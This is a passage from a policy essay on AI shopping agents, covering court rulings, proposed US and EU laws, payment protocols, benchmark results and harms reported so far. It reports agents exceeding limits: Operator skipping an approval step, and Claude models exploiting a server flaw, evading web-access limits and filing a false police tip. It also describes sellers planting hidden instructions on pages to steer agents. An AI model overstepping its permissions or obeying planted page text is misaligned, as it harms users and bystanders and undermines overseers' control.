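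That reasoning may not protect every agent. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's own computers, so it would be harder to argue that only the user had visited the shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided the question on the facts before it. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* adds that the judges said they were not setting any broader principle about AI agents or about liability under other laws. A shop can therefore still sue for trespass or breach of its site's terms, and federal courts outside the western states need not follow the ruling.

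The judges also weighed the public interest, writing that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Their main worry differed from that of the judge in eBay's 2000 case, who feared that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and overload the site.

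Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so it did not decide the whole lawsuit. The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve agents, and a shop can still try to block them by technical means.

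The decision helped Amazon's customers, but it could also hurt them. If an agent's visit to the shop counts as the customer's own, a court may find it easier to hold that she bought the printer. A computer fraud case doesn't control contract law, but this one fits the view of the agent as a tool.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants Congress to settle the question of access by statute. On 21 July 2026 he announced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act as part of a package of AI bills, and it is now before the Senate as S. 5051. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he said Congress could help shape the future or "spend the next decade scrambling to catch up".

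Warner's June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Users would have the right to appoint an agent to shop or manage their accounts, and platforms would have to provide an interface for those agents on fair terms. A platform could charge agents that use the interface heavily, but only in proportion to the cost and risk of serving them. It could refuse an agent that repeatedly helped fraudsters or whose maker had not registered with the FTC. If a platform refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the maker time to fix the problem, provisionally fourteen days. Under the draft, Amazon could no longer exclude Perplexity simply because it preferred to.

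In return for access, agents would owe duties to their users. An agent would have to show the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, protect the user's data and keep records that she could see. It could not benefit itself at her expense, or act against her "directions or reasonable expectations". Buying the $480 printer would go against directions, and booking the flight with a one-hour connection would go against reasonable expectations, even though the traveller never mentioned connection times. Terms of service could not remove these duties.

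The draft is much weaker on what happens after an agent breaks these duties. They don't determine whether the user, the shop or the agent's maker bears the loss. A user could complain to the FTC, which would enforce the act and could count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. But the duties bind the agent, which the draft defines as software, and software cannot pay anybody. The maker must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and is responsible for their violations only if they form "a pattern or practice". One wrong printer is not a pattern, so the woman in Ohio would have a clear right but no obvious way to use it to recover her $280.

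Some of the drafting also needs work. A person who runs an agent for herself counts as its provider, so she would apparently have to register with the FTC before it could use a platform's interface.

Like ESIGN, the bill is both enabling and protective law. It would give agent companies a right of entry that the Ninth Circuit did not give them, and in return they would owe duties to users.

S. 5051 will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, Warner would have to introduce it again. If it is enacted, the FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules, which is fast for an agency that spent five years on its click-to-cancel rule before a court struck it down.

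### Europe's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and the 27 national laws that carry it out, with one regulation. It would also add rules on manipulative web design, influencers, subscriptions and other online practices. The subscription rules might have stopped the American discount clubs, because a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended.

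Article 26 covers AI agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, describes three settings that an agent must offer on first use. The user can confirm every purchase, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a price above her limit), or let the agent buy without asking. She must choose one expressly and can change it at any time. Before asking her to confirm a purchase, the agent must show her the main facts about it, including the price and the seller's identity.

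These rules would apply to a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as to an independent agent, but not to financial services. The definition of an "automated system" does not depend on the EU's AI Act. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal, that the law firm Bristows thinks the definition could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

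A buyer in Europe could use the second setting to require confirmation for any printer above €200. If the agent then ordered one for €480 without asking, its provider would probably have broken Article 26. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a breach of any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, which would give anyone harmed the remedies EU law already provides for such practices. She could return the printer within fourteen days anyway, so those remedies would help her more with a flight or a hotel, where that right does not apply.

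The strictest provision concerns conflicts of interest. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another such conflict with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the user to confirm, even if the user has told it never to ask. Legal 500 observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. This could affect a common business model. OpenAI's first checkout feature in ChatGPT was free for users and charged sellers a small fee on completed sales, though it also asked the user to confirm every order.

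Warner's draft would forbid an agent to benefit at its user's expense, whereas the European rule allows the sale if the user agrees to it. The American rule is stronger on paper, but enforcing it would require proof that the agent's choice left the user worse off. The European rule requires proof only that a payment was made and that the agent did not ask for the user's agreement.

The confirmations will only work if people read them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises another part of the act, on addictive features such as endless scrolling, because it relies on users to switch them off. She compares this to cookie notices, which companies made difficult to get through. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but her criticism seems to apply to them too. A new user who wants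 a printer will be tempted to pick whichever setting stops the questions, and an agent that earns commissions could ask so often that the user stops reading the requests.

The Commission would be able to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious cross-border infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time, but that figure covers far more than agents.

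The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. It would apply twelve months after it entered into force. The EU adopted its E-Commerce Directive about nineteen months after the Commission proposed it, and its distance selling directive after about five years. At those speeds, the act would apply between mid-2029 and late 2032. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a German collection of experts' comments on the proposal, cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030, about five years after Operator's release.

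National authorities in Europe have also begun to look at AI agents. France's competition authority published a non-binding opinion on how competition works among them, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026).

### Protocols and card programs

Payment companies acted first. Mastercard announced its Agent Pay program on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced a similar one, Intelligent Commerce, the next day, about three months after Operator's release. The networks did not promise their debit card holders zero liability until 2000, six years after the Sting CD sale.

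Both programs replace the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number for one particular agent. The bank and the network can see that an agent is paying, the customer can limit its spending, and a thief who steals the token cannot easily use it elsewhere. In October 2025 Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish an approved agent from a hostile bot. The protocol addresses one of Amazon's complaints, that Comet did not identify itself.

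Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by recording what the user wanted. Google announced it on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. If the user is present, she approves a particular basket of goods, and her device signs a record of the items and the price, which Google calls a cart mandate. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. The agent can then complete the purchase if it finds something that meets them. A further record shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

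These mandates rely on the same kind of signature as Utah's failed 1995 act. Utah expected shoppers to get certificates and manage their keys themselves. Thirty years later, phone software can do that for them, and nobody has to use the system for a purchase to be valid.

If the woman in Ohio had signed an intent mandate with a limit of $200, the payment company could have refused the $480 order. If the order had gone through anyway, she would have had strong evidence of what she had authorized. If the shop had agreed to use the mandate to check for errors, it could also have provided the agreed procedure that UETA's rule on mistakes requires. In a court applying the UN Model Law of 2024, the mandate would have shown that the shop knew her limit.

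But proof of what the user authorized does not determine who pays for a bad purchase. If the agent stays within the mandate and buys a bad printer for $190, the signed record is evidence against the user. Card networks designed their chargeback categories for stolen cards, missing parcels and goods that do not match their description, and poor judgment by the buyer's own software fits none of them well. A network can add a category, or a promise to cover agents' mistakes, much faster than Congress can pass a law, and can withdraw either just as fast.

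The other weakness is that a signed price limit protects the user only if someone who handles the order checks it. In late November 2026, four-fifths of the agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, where an agent may simply type in a card number. Most purchases by agents may therefore fall outside the best private rules.

### Who is asking for law

In 1999 technology and financial companies wanted legislation, and consumer advocates wanted conditions attached to it. Industry demand for legislation is now much weaker, at least in the United States. UETA already lets agents make contracts, and the payments industry largely thinks existing law can handle agents. Amazon went to court rather than to Congress. Perplexity won there, with help from civil liberties groups that had no commercial interest in shopping agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth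 Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes how the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer fraud laws.

Much of the demand in Europe for rules on agents came from scholars. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argued in an August 2025 paper that the Digital Fairness Act should cover agents explicitly, to protect consumers and to give companies that sell agents legal certainty (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). In February 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, still called agents the "blind spot" of the political debate. Nine months later the Commission's proposal included two articles on agents, and its impact assessment cites Busch's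 work, according to Dolejš. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch welcomes the result and says it fills gaps that the AI Act left.

Busch was influential partly because the Commission had been reviewing its consumer law since 2022 and was already drafting a large bill, so it could add agents with little extra work. American consumer advocates have no similar bill to add their requests to. Consumer Reports, whose publisher objected to UETA in 1999, has joined researchers at Stanford in a project on agents that stay loyal to their users, but such projects produce standards and prototypes rather than legislation.

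Another difference is that hardly anyone with influence stood to lose from the laws of 1999 and 2000. Most of the law that people are asking for now is protective, and it would burden companies with the means to resist. Warner's bill would make the largest platforms open their sites to rivals, which Amazon has already spent a year in court trying to avoid. The bill would give agent companies access, but also duties that they could not remove by contract.

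Nobody has yet begun the kind of work that produced UETA. None of the new projects that the Uniform Law Commission approved in February 2026 was about AI agents. UETA took three years to draft and another three to reach forty states. At that pace, a committee that started in 2027 would finish its text in 2030 and reach forty states in 2033, if the act were as uncontroversial as UETA. An act that decided who pays for an agent's mistakes would probably divide the states more, as UCITA did.

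## Harms recorded so far when AI agents buy and act for people

The need for a law on AI agents' mistakes depends partly on how much those mistakes cost. Researchers have run many experiments in which agents spent money badly, but there are far fewer reports of real customers losing money, and official complaint figures are little help in measuring these losses.

### Going over the budget

One circulating figure is that agents exceed the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget is mid-range. It appears to come from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine AI models bargained with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost, and the buyer was instructed to refuse any deal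 it could not afford.

The 10% figure applies only to the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, and the other seven models in less than 5%. No model overspent when its budget at least matched the list price, so the risk is greatest when a user asks for something that costs more than she has allowed. If each budget level counted equally, Qwen's rate at the three budgets below list price would average almost 20%, which is probably the origin of the higher figure.

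Some buying agents with large budgets told the seller how much they could spend when asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then asked for that amount, even if it was above the list price, and the agent accepted. The stronger models did not overpay in this way.

Those nine models are now old. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve newer ones on 80 tasks each. In a typical task, the agent had to buy data from simulated sellers, answer a financial question, stay within a budget and file an expense report. It paid in real money, though only a few cents at a time. Some sellers cheated, for example by charging again for data the agent already had or by quoting more than their listed price.

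The agents made a payment or budget error in 119 of 960 runs, or about 12%. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no such errors and completed 79 of their 80 tasks. GPT-6 Luna, which is much cheaper to run, completed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. When a seller demanded a second payment, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine times. A shopper may not know which model runs her agent, and therefore which of these results applies to her.

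Errors in this test don't measure what shoppers lose, because a model that fails a task can spend less than one that passes. In one task Sonnet paid $0.001 a second time for a file it already had, and failed, having spent $0.013 in all. Opus refused the second payment, bought the file from another seller for $0.010, and passed, having spent $0.022. The benchmark's headline measure, "waste" of $21 to $71 for every $100 spent, is even less suitable for estimating shoppers' losses. For Claude Fable 5.2, more than $19 of the $21 was the cost of running the model on research answers that lost marks.

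Agents also miss savings. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) has agents fill a basket within a budget using coupons, some of which cannot be combined. The best of 22 set-ups completed 61.2% of the 291 tasks. In *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, strong models did well at shopping overall but noticeably worse at getting quantities right, choosing vouchers and tracking the balance.

### How sellers can steer an agent

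An agent can stay within its budget and still serve its user badly, because the way a shop presents its goods can change what the agent picks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, in random order. All three models they compared favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the left-hand column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

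The AI models acting as shopping agents were less likely to choose products labeled "sponsored" and more likely to choose endorsed ones. When otherwise identical products differed slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. Another AI model then rewrote a seller's product description to appeal to these agents. One rewrite significantly increased sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share.

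*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures in money what steering costs the buyer, which a share of sales does not show. The researchers showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

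At equal prices, the models chose the product at least 95% of the time with any of six additions, but the value of those additions ranged from 1.6% of the price to 21.4%. The strongest would let a seller charge about $21 more for $100 headphones before the agent became indifferent. Some of these sentences, such as a claim that thousands of customers had chosen the product, might be useful if true. But one of the largest premiums came from wording alone. The models would pay much more for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", though both sentences state the same return rate.

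The experiment included 113,472 trials, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o. It did not test people, who also respond to wording like this, so it cannot show that an agent overpays more than its user would have.

Agents can do badly even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals for customers and others sold them for restaurants. Agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. When the search tool returned a hundred restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of suitable meals minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

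### Traps on the page

A dishonest site can also change an order while the agent is completing it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), agents shopped on test sites that altered the price or slipped extra items into the basket. When the price changed, the violation rate was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 90% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even with a prompt intended to prevent violations. Only a limited number of runs reached checkout, so these percentages may rest on few cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. A signed limit would catch a price that changes on the way to checkout, but most agent orders do not carry one.

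Other traps use text that looks like instructions. An agent reads a shop's page and its user's request as one stream of words, so a site owner can plant such sentences on the page, sometimes hidden from human visitors. An agent that follows them may favour one shop or ignore the user's conditions. Bansal and colleagues tested planted instructions in their simulated market, along with invented awards and false warnings about rival restaurants. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written pages made search assistants already in public use promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. An honest shop can therefore lose sales without ever dealing with the agent.

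Asking the user to approve every purchase would stop many of these errors, but not the subtler steering, because a slightly inflated price looks normal on a confirmation screen. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) points out that constant confirmation also makes the user do the supervision they bought the agent to avoid.

### Mistakes outside the laboratory

In February 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released Operator, the agent made one of the earliest reported mistaken purchases. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator skipped the approval step OpenAI had designed and bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees.

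Much of the later coverage warns about such purchases without documenting them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, opens with an imaginary parcel that the reader did not order. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes how the Utah broadcaster's reporters tested an Amazon tool by having it buy a product when its price dropped. It also reports a warning from Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks that a customer may have to pay if her agent misunderstands her. Neither article names a customer who lost money. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a survey in which some people regretted following AI advice on what to buy, but they presumably placed the orders themselves.

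Sellers have lost money too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its website's chatbot had given wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In a newsroom trial, Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent that ran a small shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists wanted to see the shop fail. Ordinary customers would have less time to manipulate an agent, but more to gain from doing so.

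The best-documented incidents involve agents doing tasks other than shopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic reported "minimal real-world impact" and considered these cases much less severe than security incidents it disclosed earlier that year, in which its models gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems.

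The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it filled in the form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

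Anthropic did not discover the false tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The traveller whose agent booked a one-hour connection had the same problem, because nobody lists every sensible restriction in advance.

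These were Anthropic's own tests, so they show what an agent can do but not how often customers' agents do it. The results are public because Anthropic reviewed its records and published what it found. A customer's agent might leave no such records, or leave records that nobody reads.

### What the official figures leave out

Complaint figures could show how often agents buy the wrong thing only if someone records that an agent placed the order. It is not clear whether the FTC, the CFPB or the card networks yet count such disputes separately. The two agencies rely on customers' reports, and a customer may write only that she received the wrong printer. The card networks classify chargebacks by what went wrong, not by who placed the order. An order that an agent typed into a shop's ordinary web page can look like any other card payment.

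Banks also lack information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The panel, held in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, discussed how a bank could check what a customer had delegated. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that records from Google's payment protocol can show what information each party saw if they later disagree. Those records would help, but they exist only for orders that go through the protocol.

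Without a separate count, nobody can say how many agent purchases customers dispute, whether agents cause more disputes per order than people do, or who pays for them. Early counts of internet fraud were also poor, but they at least recorded that the sale took place online. Complaint figures will also leave out shoppers who, like most members of the discount clubs, don't notice a loss, such as when an agent pays 10% too much because of a sentence in a product description.

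### Who bears the harm

The table sorts the harms by who suffers them and by whether anyone can undo them.

| Who loses | What happens | Evidence so far | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent buys the wrong thing or exceeds a limit | Experiments and a few news reports | Often, if the shop accepts returns, but not for many flights or fresh food |
| User | The agent overpays because of wording or position | Experiments | Rarely, because the user does not notice |
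| Merchant | A customer refuses the goods or disputes the payment | Predictions by lawyers and banks | Partly, since the goods may come back but the shop still pays postage and fees |
| Merchant | The shop's own agent gives away stock or makes a promise | A newsroom trial and the Air Canada case | Only if the customer agrees or the law lets the shop withdraw |
| Bank | It cannot prove that the customer authorized a payment | Predictions by banks | Sometimes, by passing the loss to the shop |
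| Bystander | The agent sends false information or enters a system without permission | Anthropic's reports | Partly, if someone finds out in time |

A returned printer is the mildest case. A mistaken purchase can be permanent if the agent pays in stablecoin, because nobody can reverse the payment once it has settled, as Chen and colleagues note. Card payments leave more options, though Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. At the November panel, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, which would give them a reason to prevent it.

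A refund cannot undo some harms, such as an agent telling a seller its user's budget. Bystanders are in the weakest position because they have no contract with anyone involved. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no agent or order to cancel, and for 81 days they did not know there was anything to correct.

### A rough estimate of a year's losses

An estimate of what American users lose has to start with what their agents spend. Online retail sales were $340.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.36 trillion a year. According to Forter's figures from the peak shopping season, agents accounted for between 0.2% and 0.9% of online spending. *Preference Is Not Permission* describes uptake of checkout features on AI platforms as limited, which fits these small shares.

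The other assumptions are guesses, only loosely guided by the experiments. The middle column below assumes that 2% of the money goes on wrong purchases, which is within the range of budget breaches by the better models in Zhu and colleagues' test, and that users get half of that money back through returns and refunds. It also assumes that agents overpay by 1% on everything else. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2% more than buyers with strong ones.

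| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of online spending | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Agents' spending in a year | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Share spent on wrong purchases | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of that money users never recover | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Overpayment on all other purchases | none | 1% | 3% |
| **Users' loss in a year** | **$3 million** | **$108 million** | **$810 million** |

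In the middle case, wrong purchases cost users about $54 million and overpayment about $53 million. The total is not far below the average of $140 million a year that the discount clubs took from online shoppers. The high estimate is more than 200 times the low one, so the losses could be trivial or could already deserve a regulator's attention.

It probably overstates the losses in 2026 itself, because agents placed far fewer orders earlier in the year than in late November. It also leaves out theft through planted instructions and losses to shops, banks and bystanders. It doesn't count the money and time that agents save their users either. A user whose agent finds lower prices than she would have found may come out ahead even after an occasional bad purchase.

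If agents spent ten times as much and made errors at the same rates, the middle estimate of losses would pass $1 billion a year. Better models could offset much of that growth if the companies selling shopping agents use them instead of cheaper ones. Three of the twelve models that Chen and colleagues tested made no payment errors.

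## The argument from online commerce to AI agents, premise by premise

One way to estimate when Congress will legislate on AI agents' mistakes is to study Senator Warner's bill, including who supports it, who will fight it and how much time the Senate has. Another is to set the bill aside and look at how long Congress took to act on similar problems. People tend to focus on the details of the case in front of them, which usually makes their estimates too optimistic.

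*Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department by Kahneman and Tversky (1977), explained why. Someone planning a building thinks about its parts and forgets that other buildings usually finish late. Late deliveries, strikes and bad weather may each be unlikely, but there is a good chance that at least one will happen. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting error the planning fallacy. Similarly, a bill in Congress with an even chance at each of five hurdles, such as a committee vote or a vote in the other chamber, would have about a 3% chance of clearing all five.

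Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy in five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds out how they turned out, and makes her own estimate for the new case. She then judges how well such estimates usually predict results, and the worse they predict, the further she moves hers towards the class average. In their example, a publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He thinks he could pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well his impressions predict sales. He should therefore keep only 60% of the gap between 4,000 and 12,000, which gives a corrected forecast of 8,800 copies. They warned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

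Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large building projects, turned the idea into a working method called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on how it has worked since. Past projects of one type often have a typical overrun, such as 40% for railways and 157% for the Olympic Games, which a planner can add to a new budget. Britain requires the method for cost estimates on government transport projects. It improved forecasts for 420 buildings in Turkey, but a study in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because road and bridge estimates there were already fairly accurate. Critics object that it corrects for past results without explaining what caused them.

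It is much harder to say which past laws resemble a law on AI agents than to compare one railway with others. Kahneman and Tversky saw this difficulty even with books. A publisher could compare a new novel with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with novels in general. The author's own books are the closest match, but there may be only three. There is plenty of data on novels in general, but many of them are nothing like the new one. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo as saying that the choice takes "both art and science". A forecaster who wants a particular answer can also choose the comparison that gives it.

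The argument from online commerce picks the laws that followed the web as its class. It has four premises:

1. AI agents resemble early online shops in the ways that affect lawmaking.
2. The laws that followed the web give a usable figure for the lag.
3. The same forces still determine how fast legislators act.
4. The technology is changing at a similar speed, so a lag of a given number of years means much the same thing.

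If all four hold, law on AI agents should take about as long as law on online shopping did.

### Premise 1: AI agents resemble early online shops

Online commerce and AI agents have many similarities. In 1995 buyers could not see the person they were paying, and in 2026 they cannot see why an agent chose one printer over another. Nobody counted online fraud systematically at first, and it isn't clear that anyone yet counts disputes over agents' purchases separately. Both technologies began under general laws that did not mention them.

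The main objection is that an agent uses discretion. A web shop in 1995 sent the customer what she had clicked on. AAA-ICDR, the arbitration body that Bridget McCormack heads, calls the comparison between agents and online commerce "imperfect" for this reason. The rules for online commerce could rely on people who consented and whom a court could hold to account, whereas agents may act very fast with little human involvement. The Consumer Bankers Association makes the same point by comparing agents with automatic bill payments. A customer who sets up autopay for her electric bill on the 15th knows what will happen, but one who tells an agent to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old authorizes the purchase before anyone has chosen the laptop.

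But people have delegated purchases to brokers, travel agents and estate agents for centuries, and the law has long dealt with intermediaries who serve someone else's interests. One participant in the bankers' symposium suggested copying the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974, which bans kickbacks for referring home buyers to services such as title insurance. Warner also draws on this legal tradition. He wants AI agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must legally put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

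So discretion matters for only some harms. If an agent pays a fake shop, or signs its user up for a free trial that turns into a subscription, the user is in much the same position as if she had clicked herself, and the record since 1994 is a fair guide. If the agent picks a worse product because the seller pays its maker, the law on human intermediaries is a better precedent. However, that law is a poor reference class for response times, because nobody can date the first kickback.

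Agents also differ from early web shops because only a few companies run them. The laws against online harms worked best when a handful of companies could stop the harm. A rule for agents would mostly need to reach a few large AI companies, so it could take effect sooner after it passed. But those companies can afford to lobby against it, while small website owners in 1998 could not.

### Premise 2: the record gives a usable figure

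Six of the online harms got a federal response. If we count from the first encrypted web sale in August 1994, the response took about 4.2 years for children's data, 5.3 for domain names, 9.3 for spam, 16.4 for subscription charges, 23.9 for sales tax and 28.4 for anonymous marketplace sellers. The median is about 12.9 years.

Those six leave out the general privacy statute that Congress has not passed. An average can't include the lag for that law because its final length is unknown, but a median can, because it depends only on rank and this lag is already the longest. With seven cases, the median is the fourth, 16.4 years, which is three and a half years longer than the median of the six.

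OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. Adding 12.9 years to that date gives late 2037, and adding 16.4 years gives mid-2041. ESIGN, the enabling law, took 5.9 years, and the same interval would give the end of 2030.

The most obvious reason not to read these dates as predictions is that they rest on only six cases. If the six lags were random draws from a larger population, the range from the shortest to the longest would have about a 97% chance of containing the population's median. That range is 4.2 to 28.4 years, which corresponds to 2029 to 2053. A seventh draw would have only a five-in-seven chance of falling within it. Kahneman and Tversky warned that sparse data cannot support reliable estimates of extreme outcomes.

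They aren't random draws, either, since the budget calendar helped set some of the dates. The list also includes only harms that seemed to need a new rule, so it leaves out frauds that old law could deal with, such as Brian Corzine's credit kits. The median therefore overstates the wait for protection against many ordinary online frauds.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. The median for the six is about 10.3 years when counted from the first sign of each harm. Adding that to February 2025, when Operator bought eggs without asking, gives mid-2035. Counting from the first web sale and Operator's release gives a date two and a half years later.

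A forecaster who has followed Warner's bill can use Kahneman and Tversky's correction to take account of what she knows about it. Suppose she expects Congress to act in early 2029, four years after Operator. Suppose also that people who follow Congress closely correctly predict 65% of the time which of two problems it will deal with first, a guess that may be too high. She should then move only 30% of the way from 12.9 years to four, which gives 10.2 years, or spring 2035.

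### Cards and cash machines as another class

The Consumer Bankers Association points to a different precedent, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which it says Congress passed in 1978, "when electronic payments were as new as agentic commerce is today". It says the act's limits on customers' losses gave people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payment. In a letter to the White House science office, it also credited the act with the widespread acceptance of online banking (Consumer Bankers Association, 2025). When the association published its paper on agents, its president, Lindsey Johnson, said that protections should develop alongside the technology and "not years after problems emerge" (Consumer Bankers Association).

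Credit cards came first. Bank of America launched BankAmericard, which later became Visa, in Fresno, California, in September 1958. During the 1960s banks mailed cards to millions of people who had not asked for them, and thieves stole some from mailboxes. The forerunner of Mastercard wrote rules for its member banks in 1966. In October 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and capped cardholders' liability at $50, and in October 1974 it gave cardholders the right to dispute a bill. These laws came about 12 and 16 years after BankAmericard's launch.

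Legislation came sooner for cash machines. Chemical Bank opened what historians usually count as the first American one on Long Island in September 1969, and Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nine years later. Preparation helped, because the 1974 law on billing disputes had also set up a national commission on electronic transfers, which reported to Congress in 1977, before most Americans had used the machines.

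The bankers' account gives Congress a little too much credit. Cash machines were nine years old in 1978, while AI agents were less than a year old when the association wrote its paper. It is also unclear how much of the confidence came from the statute. Debit cards spread mainly in the 1990s, and the association says the card networks added their own, more generous promises to win people over.

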